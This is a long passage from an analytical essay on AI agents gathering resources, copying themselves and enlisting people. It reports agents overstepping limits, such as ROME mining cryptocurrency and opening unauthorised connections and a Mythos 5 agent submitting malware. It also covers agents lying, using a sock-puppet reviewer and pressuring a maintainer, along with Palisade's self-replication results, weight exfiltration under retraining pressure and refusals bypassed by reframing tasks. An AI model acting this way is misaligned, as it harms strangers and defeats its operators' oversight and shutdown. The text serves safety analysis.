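The test can't show whether the agents wanted to survive, although the researchers describe it as putting them under survival pressure. The prompt ordered the agents to keep the service running, and an agent that cared only about following this order would have behaved much like one that wanted to survive. The test does show that an agent's behaviour in one situation is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. A company that had tested Claude Sonnet 4 only under load would have been badly misled.

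*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a risk report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, presents the shrinking-service test as a new scenario. But the prompt and the figures for all 21 agents are unchanged, so this is the same experiment, not a second confirmation. The report covers newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro elsewhere, but this test includes no models newer than mid-2025.

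Liu and colleagues emphasise that the agents rarely solved the problem. Only seven of the 21 ever created a suitable new group, and the most successful, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, did so in seven of ten attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in two, yet reached the highest replica count of all. An incompetent agent may cost an operator more than a competent one, because it keeps adding replicas that don't help.

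### Training hardware diverted to mining

A case from outside these tests involves ROME, an open-source model for agents that write code and use tools. Its developers' paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that during training the agent mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors meant for training.

The developers first learned of the problem early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from their training servers, including attempts to reach internal machines and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. They suspected a network misconfiguration or an outside attacker. When the violations recurred, they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the relevant steps itself, although none of its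 tasks included instructions to do so.

The developers had little to gain from inventing this, and the match between two separate sets of records is good evidence that the agent was responsible. Their account is short, though, and omits how much computing power was lost and who would have received the proceeds. They call the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, but they don't explain how mining would have helped the agent earn one.

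The ROME agent expanded only partly through existing permissions. It mined cryptocurrency on processors that the developers had already provisioned, so a quota on total computing power might never have taken effect. But it also opened an unauthorised remote-access connection to an outside address, which crossed a boundary in the ordinary sense. The firewall caught the mining because it produced suspicious network traffic. Sixty unnecessary replicas of a chat service would probably not have triggered the same alarm.

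### What quotas and approval cover

Cloud engineers might find much of this familiar. Ordinary software that adds machines automatically can also grow out of control, and engineers usually prevent this by limiting the total and requiring a person to approve any increase. A quota of 20 solves the chat service problem whatever the agent's reasons for growing, and it requires almost nothing to implement.

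Zhang and colleagues accept that strict access controls and approval procedures may be enough to contain current models in large companies. But they argue that thousands of individual developers and small teams give agents direct control of a cluster without these protections, and that more capable agents might find ways around them. The first argument is persuasive, but the second is a prediction that their experiment doesn't test. Their overuse rates are best read as a measure of how often a quota would have been needed.

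There is also evidence that people leave quotas out. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, mostly by buying computing through calls to a language model. A program that retries a failed call for a few cents each time can spend thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The cases come from public bug reports, so they show that the problem recurs across many projects but not how common it is.

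Agents do not reliably track their own budgets. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked five leading agents to estimate their remaining budget as they worked, and found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between general ability and budget awareness. According to *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), earlier research found that models systematically underestimate their future use, and that use varies widely between runs of the same task. This variation also makes it hard to set a quota, because one large enough for the heaviest legitimate run leaves plenty of room for waste in the others.

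A quota also has to count the right things:

- **New groups.** A limit of three replicas per group would have allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two groups of three. The limit has to cover everything the agent starts.
- **Small requests.** If only requests for more than 10 replicas need approval, an agent adding 8 at a time can go from 2 to 66 without asking anyone. The approver has to see the total.
- **Simultaneous spending.** Suppose five agents share a budget with $10 left. Each checks the balance, sees $10 and spends $4, so together they spend $20. Khan found this pattern in 11 cases and reproduced it in a test, where uncoordinated agents exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. Versions that properly controlled access to the shared budget never did.

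Engineers can fix all of these problems by correctly maintaining a single total, but they also have to decide what happens when the agent reaches its limit. SWE-agent, a system for repairing software, stops at its spending limit and submits whatever edits it has made. That is fine for a code repair, but a service handling emergency calls can't simply stop adding computing power during a disaster.

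### Capacity from another provider

A cloud provider's quota counts only what that provider supplies. If a company has accounts with three providers and a quota of 20 replicas at each, its agent can run 60 while every provider's records show it within the limit. The company can add up the usage across all three accounts if it knows about them. Khan offers a budgeting tool that caps total spending across several providers, but it can count only the spending that passes through it.

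An agent with a company payment card could open a fourth account. The new provider would see an ordinary customer well within its quota, and the company might learn of the account only from the monthly bill. If the agent used someone else's credentials, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, the bill would go to a stranger. Change approval wouldn't help either, because the agent would have no reason to ask the company's approvers.

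The company can make it harder for the agent to get extra computing power by withholding payment cards and outside logins and by blocking its network access to other providers. These measures restrict the agent's sources, and the quota limits how much it can take from those that remain.

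## Experiments in which models copy themselves to new machines

A quota limits only the computing power from a company's own accounts. If an agent breaks into a stranger's machine and installs a working copy of itself there, the stranger pays for the computing power, and the copy may then do the same to a third machine. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested also copied themselves, but inside a cluster they already had permission to use. In May 2026, Palisade Research published a test in which the agent had to break into a machine before copying itself there.

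### Palisade's experiment

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports more than 1,000 trials. In the basic version, two containers on an isolated network stood in for separate machines. One ran the agent and the other ran a web application with a deliberate weakness. The agent received a single prompt to break into the second machine and set up a copy of the model there, along with its harness, the program that gives the model its task and carries out its commands. The agent then worked without human help. A trial succeeded if the copy answered requests.

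Palisade made the targets easy. Each had one simple weakness and no firewall or intrusion detection, and the prompt named the machine to attack. Each application also held login details for the whole machine, which Palisade says is rare in real applications.

The table covers seven of the ten models. The Qwen models have open weights, so anyone can download them. The success rate excludes trials in which the model refused the task.

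| Model | Trials | Refused | Took full control of the target | Produced a working copy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 30 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 25 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 28 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 35 | 29 | 81% |

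GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy, while GPT-5.4 did so in 12 of the 36 trials it didn't refuse.

Most of these models were much better at breaking into machines than at copying themselves. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 trials but produced only two working copies. An analyst who listed self-replication as the only hazard would record two instances of the hazard, even though the agent gained control of another machine in every trial.

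Some of the copying failures look fixable. According to Palisade, late failures usually happened because the file transfer timed out or the agent filled its context window. Palisade did not tune the harness or prompts for any particular model, so someone who did might get higher success rates on the same targets.

### Copies that make copies

To test whether a copy could continue the process, the researchers saved the state of a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B and used it to start new trials against a machine with a different weakness. Excluding refusals, 9% of these trials succeeded. Trials that started from one of the resulting second-generation copies succeeded 6% of the time. If each agent got only one try, a chain of copies would therefore reach the third copy about once in 900 attempts.

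The targets also changed, so the falling rates don't show that copies get weaker. The agents took full control of the target in 96% of trials at the third step, compared with 64% at the first. Most of their failures at the third step came after that, while they were moving the weights and starting the new model.

In a separate demonstration, the researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with one prompt. The model broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy reached the fourth. This took 2 hours 41 minutes, an average of 54 minutes per copy, and the researchers then ended the experiment.

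That chain shows that the process can work on real machines, but one chain is weak evidence of how often it would. If the model had a one-in-three chance at each step, as it did against the first target, about 1 chain in 27 would get that far. The agents also never had to search for a target, because the researchers had set up each machine to point to the next. Palisade thinks the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable machines with the powerful graphics processors that the copies need.

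### Open weights and guarded weights

Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers, so they could not copy their own weights in this experiment and installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate is therefore not a rate of self-exfiltration, and not quite a rate of self-replication, because the new agent is a different and less capable model. If Opus 4.6 started a chain this way, the 81% would apply only to the first step, since Qwen would carry out the later ones.

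Palisade presents the Claude and GPT figures as an estimate of what open-weight models will be able to do as they catch up. The figures are reasonable for that purpose, but they don't indicate how likely Claude is to escape from Anthropic.

The Qwen models copied their own weights, which were already public. In some trials, the agent had the new machine download the model from Hugging Face instead of sending the roughly 119 gigabytes across the network. A model with private weights would first have to get them past the developer's security, including any limits on outgoing data, and the experiment didn't test whether a model could do that.

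### Testing the steps separately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench in 2025. The benchmark divides replication into four stages: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing the model, and keeping it running. Its tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider, though these outside services are often simulated. An agent that did these things could acquire machines without breaking into any.

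According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power and struggled to install a model and keep it running.

A 60% score on the parts does not mean a 60% chance of completing the whole. If replication took four steps and a model had an independent 60% chance at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time:

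0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13

In Palisade's experiments, a single weak step made most replication attempts fail. Claude Opus 4.5 took control of the target in every trial it attempted and copied the weights in 32 of 37, but only six of the copies answered requests.

AISI therefore claims only that a model unable to do all the RepliBench tasks probably can't replicate on its own. A model that can do them all may still fail when it has to do them in sequence. As scores rise, a developer can no longer use RepliBench to argue that its model can't replicate, and needs end-to-end tests like Palisade's, preferably against defended targets.

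### Capability and propensity

All of these tests measure a model's capability to copy itself, not its propensity to try. Palisade's agents tried to copy themselves because the prompt told them to.

There is less evidence about whether models are inclined to replicate. AISI had seen no model attempt it spontaneously by the end of 2025, though researchers have set up conditions that led to attempts. Palisade cites a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to exfiltrate its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The attack on Hugging Face came after AISI's finding, but OpenAI reports no copying of weights there, so the attack is evidence of a propensity to acquire resources, not to replicate.

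A model's low propensity to copy itself offers less protection than it seems to, because someone could deliberately release an open-weight model with instructions to spread. Renting the hardware for Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour. In the four-machine chain, each agent passed the original prompt to its copy, so one instruction at the start was enough for every generation.

Refusals provide some resistance to self-copying. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time at the first step, never at the second and 78% of the time at the third, which suggests that refusals depended heavily on the setup. The researchers could often get around a refusal by presenting the task as a security exercise. When a model's weights are open, anyone can also train it not to refuse.

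### A branching model

Once copies can make copies, the chance that the first attempt succeeds is no longer enough to describe the danger. A simple branching model, of the kind used for epidemics and family trees, shows why. Suppose each copy attacks k machines, with the same chance p of producing a working copy on each. The expected number of new copies per copy is

R = kp

If the chain starts with one copy, the expected number in generation n is Rⁿ. The chain dies out if R is below 1 and can keep growing if R is above 1.

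The value of k at which R passes 1 depends on p. With Qwen3.5-122B's 19% at the first step, six attempts are enough:

6 × 0.19 = 1.14

With its 6% at the third step, it takes 17:

17 × 0.06 = 1.02

An agent that fails 94% of the time can still spread if each copy has time for 17 tries. Refusals increase the number of tries needed. Qwen3.5-122B produced 9 working copies in 124 first-step trials, counting those it refused, so if its copies refused as often as it did, each would need 14 attempts to spread.

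A chain with R above 1 may still die out, since the first few copies could fail at everything they try. Let q be the chance that a chain starting from one copy eventually dies out. That happens only if each of the k attempts either fails or produces a copy whose own line dies out, so

q = (1 − p + pq)ᵏ

For p = 0.19 and k = 6, the relevant solution is q ≈ 0.72, so about 72% of such chains die out by chance. The rest keep growing for as long as the assumptions hold.

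Models can still make copies when R is below 1. The expected total number of copies, counting the first, is 1 ÷ (1 − R). With five attempts, each with a 19% chance of success, R is 0.95 and the average chain produces 20 copies before it ends. With three attempts, R is 0.57 and the average is just over two.

#### Assumptions behind the numbers

The model assumes that:

- every copy has the same k and p
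- one attempt's result doesn't affect another's
- the supply of suitable machines never runs out
- nobody removes a copy before it has made all its attempts

None of these would hold for long on the real internet. Many machines share the same software, so an agent that can break into one can probably break into others like it, but a single fix could then block all of those break-ins. The supply of machines with suitable graphics processors is limited, and defenders would find some of the copies.

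Defences can lower R by reducing either the chance that an attempt succeeds or the number of attempts each copy makes. If better security halves the chance of success from 0.19 to 0.095, six attempts give an R of 0.57. If the chance stays at 0.19 but defenders shut down each copy after three attempts, R is also 0.57. A company that can't secure every machine could therefore still stop the spread by finding and shutting down copies quickly.

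Even without defences, p is uncertain. Nine successes in 47 trials give a 95% confidence interval for p of about 10% to 33%. With six attempts, R would be between about 0.6 and 2, so the trials don't show whether the chain would grow or die out in Palisade's laboratory.

Real targets would lower p for the models that Palisade tested, probably by a lot, but their effect on newer models is less clear. Between May 2025 and February 2026, the success rate of Anthropic's leading Opus model rose from 6% to 81% on the same targets. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model can reach the Critical level of cyber capability by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, reported preliminary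 evidence that the company's Astra model might meet the Critical threshold, and in September OpenAI classified the model at that level. This evidence is about breaking in, which was often the easier half of the task in Palisade's trials.

### Growth and the fault tree

Palisade's researchers had chosen the four machines, so an analyst could easily draw a fault tree that names every event. The top event would be "copy running in India", with an AND gate joining three successful break-ins and installations.

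For an agent on the open internet, the tree has the same loop as it did for the passwords in the sandbox example, because each copy can install more copies. If analysts cut the loop after the first copy, the tree gives the same probability whether R is 0.5 or 2, even though the chain will probably end after a copy or two when R is 0.5 and could reach hundreds of machines when R is 2.

The branching model represents that difference without a list of machines. An analyst could also use it to write a safety constraint before deployment: "Each copy must produce, on average, fewer than one further copy." The company could estimate p by testing the agent against machines like its own, and k from how long a copy is likely to run before someone finds it.

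But the model only counts copies, so an analyst still needs something like STPA to work out what each copy could command. Both estimates also come from conditions the analyst knows about, and the agent may find machines that are easier to enter or where it would go undetected for longer. The constraint is probably most useful inside a company or a large cloud provider, where someone can inspect the machines and measure how quickly staff remove an intruder.

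### Stopping every copy

A stop command either works or doesn't when an agent exists in one place, but with many copies it can work on nearly all of them and still fail. In the example with R = 1.14, a stop that misses one copy leaves a 28% chance that the chain grows back, and one that misses ten leaves a chance of about 96%. If R is below 1, the remaining copies will eventually die out on their own, though they may do damage first.

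Time matters too. Palisade found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and cites a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. Suppose each copy makes six attempts of an hour each before the next generation takes over. Ten days allow 40 generations, and

1.14⁴⁰ ≈ 190

so the fortieth generation would average about 190 copies, counting the chains that had already died out as zero. The ten-day figure comes from a 2024 report on ordinary intrusions, and a spreading AI agent might be easier to notice. The file transfers are large and the graphics processors would be busy. On the other hand, companies that work with AI move large models and run them on such processors every day.

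A developer can stop its own agents much faster. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* introduced a central system that halts the output of the company's research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each research job has an identification number. Whenever a job requests model output, OpenAI's machines check its number against a central list and refuse the request if someone has cancelled the job. If the list is unavailable, they refuse all requests.

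During the Hugging Face attack, one cancellation could have stopped an agent's output, however many outside servers the agent controlled. But a copy running on a stranger's machine generates its output there, and nothing would make that machine check OpenAI's list. In the earlier notation, Control Room strengthens the operator's control over what is already inside C(t), but it does not extend C(t) to a copy elsewhere.

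The 35 seconds also start only after a person or an automated system decides to stop the job. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. That hour is much shorter than the eight weeks in which OpenAI's agents had been reaching the internet, but slightly longer than the average step in Palisade's four-machine chain. A guarded model would probably take longer than Qwen to make its first copy, because its weights are harder to reach. If it succeeded, the stop would also have to reach the second machine.

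### Replication in developers' safety frameworks

Large AI developers publish frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic and OpenAI used to treat autonomous replication as a capability that could trigger safeguards. Both have since reduced its role, in the same years that models became much better at it.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, listed replication among the capabilities that would require its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter tier of security and deployment measures. The 2024 version replaced this with a "checkpoint", which a model would reach when it could do software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The company saw this level as a step towards more worrying systems, such as ones that earn their own money and use it to run copies of themselves, as quoted in the forum post *Anthropic rewrote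 its RSP*. According to Palisade, reaching the checkpoint did not by itself require ASL-3, and version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds altogether. Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1, issued in April, as minor.

OpenAI's first framework covered replication under a category called Model Autonomy. Version 2, from April 2025, split that category. The ability to accelerate AI research remained a Tracked Category, which OpenAI measures for each major release and can use as grounds to hold the release back. "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" became a Research Category, which OpenAI studies but does not use to hold back releases.

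OpenAI requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. It explained the change by saying that the threat models for replication were not yet mature enough. This reasoning has some merit. A copy of an agent is not a disaster in itself, and in 2025 nobody had shown in detail how replication would lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

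The definition also narrows the category considerably. It covers a model that survives, copies itself, gathers resources and commits crimes that add up to severe harm, but only if it does this without using capabilities that OpenAI tracks elsewhere. Palisade's agents spread by breaking into computers, so a model that did the same at a dangerous level would fall under Cybersecurity, which OpenAI still tracks. This is a fair answer to the complaint that OpenAI stopped watching for such models. It is a weaker answer for an agent that replicates by the route RepliBench tests, passing identity checks and renting servers. Such an agent might need no unusual hacking ability, so it might not reach the cyber threshold.

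Critics have objected to both changes. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong post about the 2024 version, called it unsettling that Anthropic had downgraded replication without explaining why. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the demand for a mature threat model, arguing that a policy to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" is doomed, particularly for autonomous replication.

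Mowshowitz's objection closely resembles the case against a fixed boundary, and it suggests that a developer that waits for a detailed route to harm may wait too long. But he doesn't say what a developer should measure, and a threshold that nobody can test is hard to enforce. Palisade's experiment suggests one possible measure, since a developer could test whether its model can complete the whole sequence against defended machines and set a threshold on the result. It would make sense to set that threshold well before R could plausibly exceed 1 outside a laboratory, because after that point safeguards on only the developer's own machines may come too late.

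Replication still appears in company policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) includes the inability to shut down a model in its definition of loss of control. The *Safety Security Framework* (2025), available on METR's website, lists self-replication as a possible source of loss of control. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to better reflect the capabilities of future models and the environments they operate in.

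## Agents that enlist people and outside services

An agent may need only an email account to get a person's help, whereas a model needs a machine with powerful graphics processors to copy itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly recruited each other, and in September 2026 another OpenAI agent queried an outside chatbot. People are harder to fit into a hazard analysis than programs because they have their own goals. They may report the agent or refuse to help it, but they may also bring in others to help it.

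### The worker who solved a puzzle for GPT-4

The best-known early case comes from the GPT-4 system card, a safety document that OpenAI published with the model in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, was checking whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

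The testers helped GPT-4 a great deal, though people often retell this as the story of a machine that decided to hire and deceive someone. GPT-4 couldn't browse the web, so a researcher operated the site for it. The testers also suggested using TaskRabbit, according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who examined their longer account in 2023. They had asked the model to reason aloud, and that reasoning included a plan to hide that it was a robot and invent an excuse. The model therefore seems to have come up with the lie itself, but not the idea of hiring someone. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at acquiring resources and replicating by itself.

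### AISI's test runs of July 2026

Three years later, agents tried to recruit strangers without anyone suggesting it. To compare two cyber ranges (simulated networks where an agent practises attacks), AISI ran seven models through them a total of 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

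SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) describes the most serious case. A Mythos 5 agent found that an open-source developer's email address used a domain that also appeared in its sandbox's network records. It wrongly concluded that infecting the developer's projects would give it control of its target in the range. It then submitted a code change containing malware to one of those projects, a network-scanning program called myNetwork.

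Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to contribute to when he spotted the malware and posted a warning. The agent insisted that the code was harmless. A second account, also created by the agent, then claimed to have reviewed the code independently. Demir began to doubt his conclusion, but he ran the code in a sandbox and confirmed that it was malicious. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he told Reuters in an interview carried by NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*.

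The table shows whom the agents in these tests tried to enlist or influence.

| Person or service | What an agent wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer of myNetwork | Approval of the malicious change | The maintainer closed the request for security reasons |
| Demir | An end to his warnings | He tested the code and stood by what he had said |
| Two developers who received emails | GitHub login details, so that the agent could approve the change itself | The attempts failed |
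| A developer's AI coding tool | Obedience to hidden instructions | AISI found no resulting harm |
| GitHub, which hosts the projects | Accounts to act through | GitHub suspended one account, and the agent appealed |
| Other agents attempting the same challenge | Collaboration | Later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left |

The person who stopped the attack also extended the agent's reach. This user, who had become suspicious, was testing the code in a sandbox that the agent could briefly access, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

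AISI learned of the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when a security tool flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. They could have done so at any time, so the agents had never left AISI's control, but nobody had been watching what the agents did online. Demir's warning was public, but he couldn't alert AISI because he didn't know that he was arguing with an AI agent or who was running it.

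### What the tests show about ordinary use

AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive. It gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber work, and did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task, but agents misbehaved in other runs with correct instructions too. Willison considers the attacks "entirely unsurprising" in these conditions. According to *Comment un étudiant texan a dénoncé une tentative de piratage*, by Marchandon, Satter and O'Hare, Anthropic responded that the conditions did not represent any of its production models.

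That response is fair for most customers but less fair for a few. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, and without the safety filters built into its generally available counterpart, Fable 5. Agents in ordinary use also commonly have internet access, but they are much less often given an attack task, a very hard target and no rules about strangers all at once.

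Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) and 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (about 3%). These rates are a poor basis for estimating how often such actions would occur elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs were not independent, since some agents picked up accounts and instructions that earlier ones had left.

AISI researchers later tested whether the behaviour was a fluke. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, each with a security challenge and a target that the model was allowed to attack. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or less.

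Three of those four were newer Anthropic models, which looks like progress. However, these models were also much more likely to identify the scenarios as alignment tests, so their good behaviour might not carry over to a setting they took to be real. Astra, by contrast, might have been more careful if it had treated its tools' results as real, since it stated in 89% of its runs that they were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues also caution that all their scenarios were cybersecurity challenges.

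#### Asking the agent whether its target is real

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas" and often described them as part of the simulation. This may have been an honest mistake, in which case better information should have stopped it.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by editing the model's summary of its own work, which it relied on to continue a long task. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue in a simulation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

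They interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which the model favoured whatever conclusion let it continue its task. The explanation is plausible but relies partly on the model's own reasoning, which may not reveal why it acted. Whatever the cause, an analyst might question a model about who is off limits, get the right answers, and wrongly conclude that it will leave those people alone.

#### Pressure on a maintainer outside a test

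A case from outside AISI's tests suggests that agents can also put pressure on people in ordinary use. Anthropic (2026) recounts how a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent running on software called OpenClaw. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. One case can't show how common such behaviour is, but it does show that an agent can treat a person's refusal as an obstacle even without a hacking task.

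### How persuasive AI can be

The maintainers in both cases turned down the agent's code, but other people might agree. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually good evidence on how well AI can persuade when someone tells it to. The researchers, some of whom work at AISI, first released the preprint in June. It covers four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

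In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points moved by humans | AI's lead, in points |
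|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place. They were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers limited it to human message length and writing speed. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

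In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence. This experiment is closer to recruitment because participants had to give something up. However, people have much better reasons to give to a well-known charity than to do an unexplained favour for a stranger.

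None of this is evidence that an AI would try to persuade anyone without instructions, since the researchers chose both the goal and the strategy. The AI's effect on opinion also mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again 5 to 10 months later. The fading matters less for recruitment than for an election campaign, because a maintainer only has to stay convinced for the few minutes it takes to approve a malicious change.

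The experiment with the slower AI suggests a possible safeguard, which is for an operator to limit how much and how quickly its agent writes to outsiders. This would probably help less on a site like GitHub, where people may take hours to reply and the agent's speed gives it less of an advantage.

### Three ways to represent a person

An analyst deciding whether to give an agent internet access could treat someone like the maintainer of myNetwork as part of the surroundings, as an event with a probability, or as another controller.

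#### As an environmental condition

In Leveson's chemical plant example, the designer assumes that the wind will blow towards the town. An analyst can similarly assume that a stranger will agree to any harmful request from an agent. The hazard is then that the agent can send unreviewed requests to people outside the company, which the company can prevent by restricting where the agent's messages go. AISI is similarly adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges and will require a positive reason for internet access.

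This treatment doesn't require the analyst to know whom the agent will approach. It also remains valid if the agent picks the most gullible person it can find, because it already assumes that everyone is gullible. But it leaves out the people who might help. Unlike the wind, a person can warn others, as Demir warned the maintainer, and an analysis that omits people like him gives no reason to make reporting easier. It may also lead the company to ban a lot of harmless correspondence.

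#### As a basic event with a probability

An analyst who finds the worst case too strict could put "outsider agrees to help" in a fault tree. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person has a 2% chance of agreeing and decides independently. If the agent asks 50 people, the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

This calculation treats every refusal as silent. Suppose that each person also has a 10% chance of making a report that stops the agent. Let p be the chance of agreement, r the chance of such a report, and S the chance that someone agrees before anyone reports, if the agent asks one person at a time and never runs out of people. The first person agrees, reports or does neither, and in the last case the agent is back where it started:

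S = p + (1 − p − r)S

which gives

S = p ÷ (p + r) = 0.02 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 0.17

Even with an unlimited number of people to ask, the agent now fails about five times in six. Encouraging people to report the agent may therefore protect the company more than encouraging them to refuse, provided that the reports reach someone who can stop it. Demir's report protected myNetwork, but r was close to zero for stopping AISI's agent.

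The trouble with the calculation is the single value of p, because the agent may be able to choose people who are likely to agree. Suppose 990 people in a group of 1,000 have a 0.1% chance of agreeing, and the other 10 have a 30% chance. The average is about 0.4%, so an agent that asks 10 people at random has about a 4% chance of success. If it can identify the 10 most willing people and asks them, its chance is

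1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

The people are the same in both cases. An analyst who measured the average, perhaps by surveying a random sample, would have badly underestimated the risk. The decisions may not be independent either. The agent used its second GitHub account to make its first one more believable, so one approach was meant to increase the chance that another would work.

Estimating the probability that people will approve an agent's request is most useful when the people are known and the requests are similar. For example, a company could send its own staff fake tickets that appear to come from the coding agent and count how many they approve, although the agent might write more persuasive tickets than the testers did.

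#### As another controller

In an STPA control structure, the maintainer is a controller who decides which changes enter the project. The maintainer's feedback is the proposed code, the discussion and any outside reviews. One unsafe control action would be "The maintainer accepts a change when it contains malware." The analyst then looks for ways this could happen, such as the maintainer trusting a second reviewer who is really the same agent.

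This treatment covers refusal, since a controller can choose not to give a command. It also covers deception as a form of false feedback, which STPA analysts already look for. And it reveals a missing connection in the AISI incident, where nobody outside had a way to report the agent to the people who could stop it. A diagram showing the maintainer, Demir, the agent and AISI would have no line from either person to AISI. An operator could partly fix this by putting a contact address on every account it gives an agent, but that would not help with accounts the agent creates under false names.

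The analyst has to include a person in the diagram before the agent has chosen one, as with the owner of an outside machine in the sandbox example. This is easier if the diagram shows roles instead of individuals. An agent might look for someone to approve a change, lend an account, make a payment or vouch for it, and the analyst can examine each role without knowing who will fill it. The diagram still can't show how much the person in a role controls, or whom they might recruit in turn.

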